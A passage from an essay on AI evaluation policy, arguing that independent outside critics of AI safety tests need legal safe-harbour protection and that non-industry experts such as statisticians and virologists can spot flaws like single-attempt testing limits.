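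Critics also need legal protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators and that companies' policies often discouraged their work. It called for a safe harbour, a promise not to penalise researchers who act in good faith. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbours, but only for auditors who comply with established best practices. This condition is sensible if those practices are storing data securely and reporting dangerous flaws to the developer before publishing them. If they also include how many attempts to give a model, researchers who think the established number is wrong would lose protection by using a different one.

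Finding critics without industry ties is hard but possible, because people can spot many faults in a test without knowing the newest models. A statistician who has never worked for an AI company can see how much a test misses when it allows only one attempt per task. A virologist can say whether a failed attempt would delay a real attacker by an afternoon or a month. Neither could build the test alone, and a developer's engineer may have to explain to both of them how the model works, but the engineer doesn't need to choose which critics the funder hires or decide what they publish.
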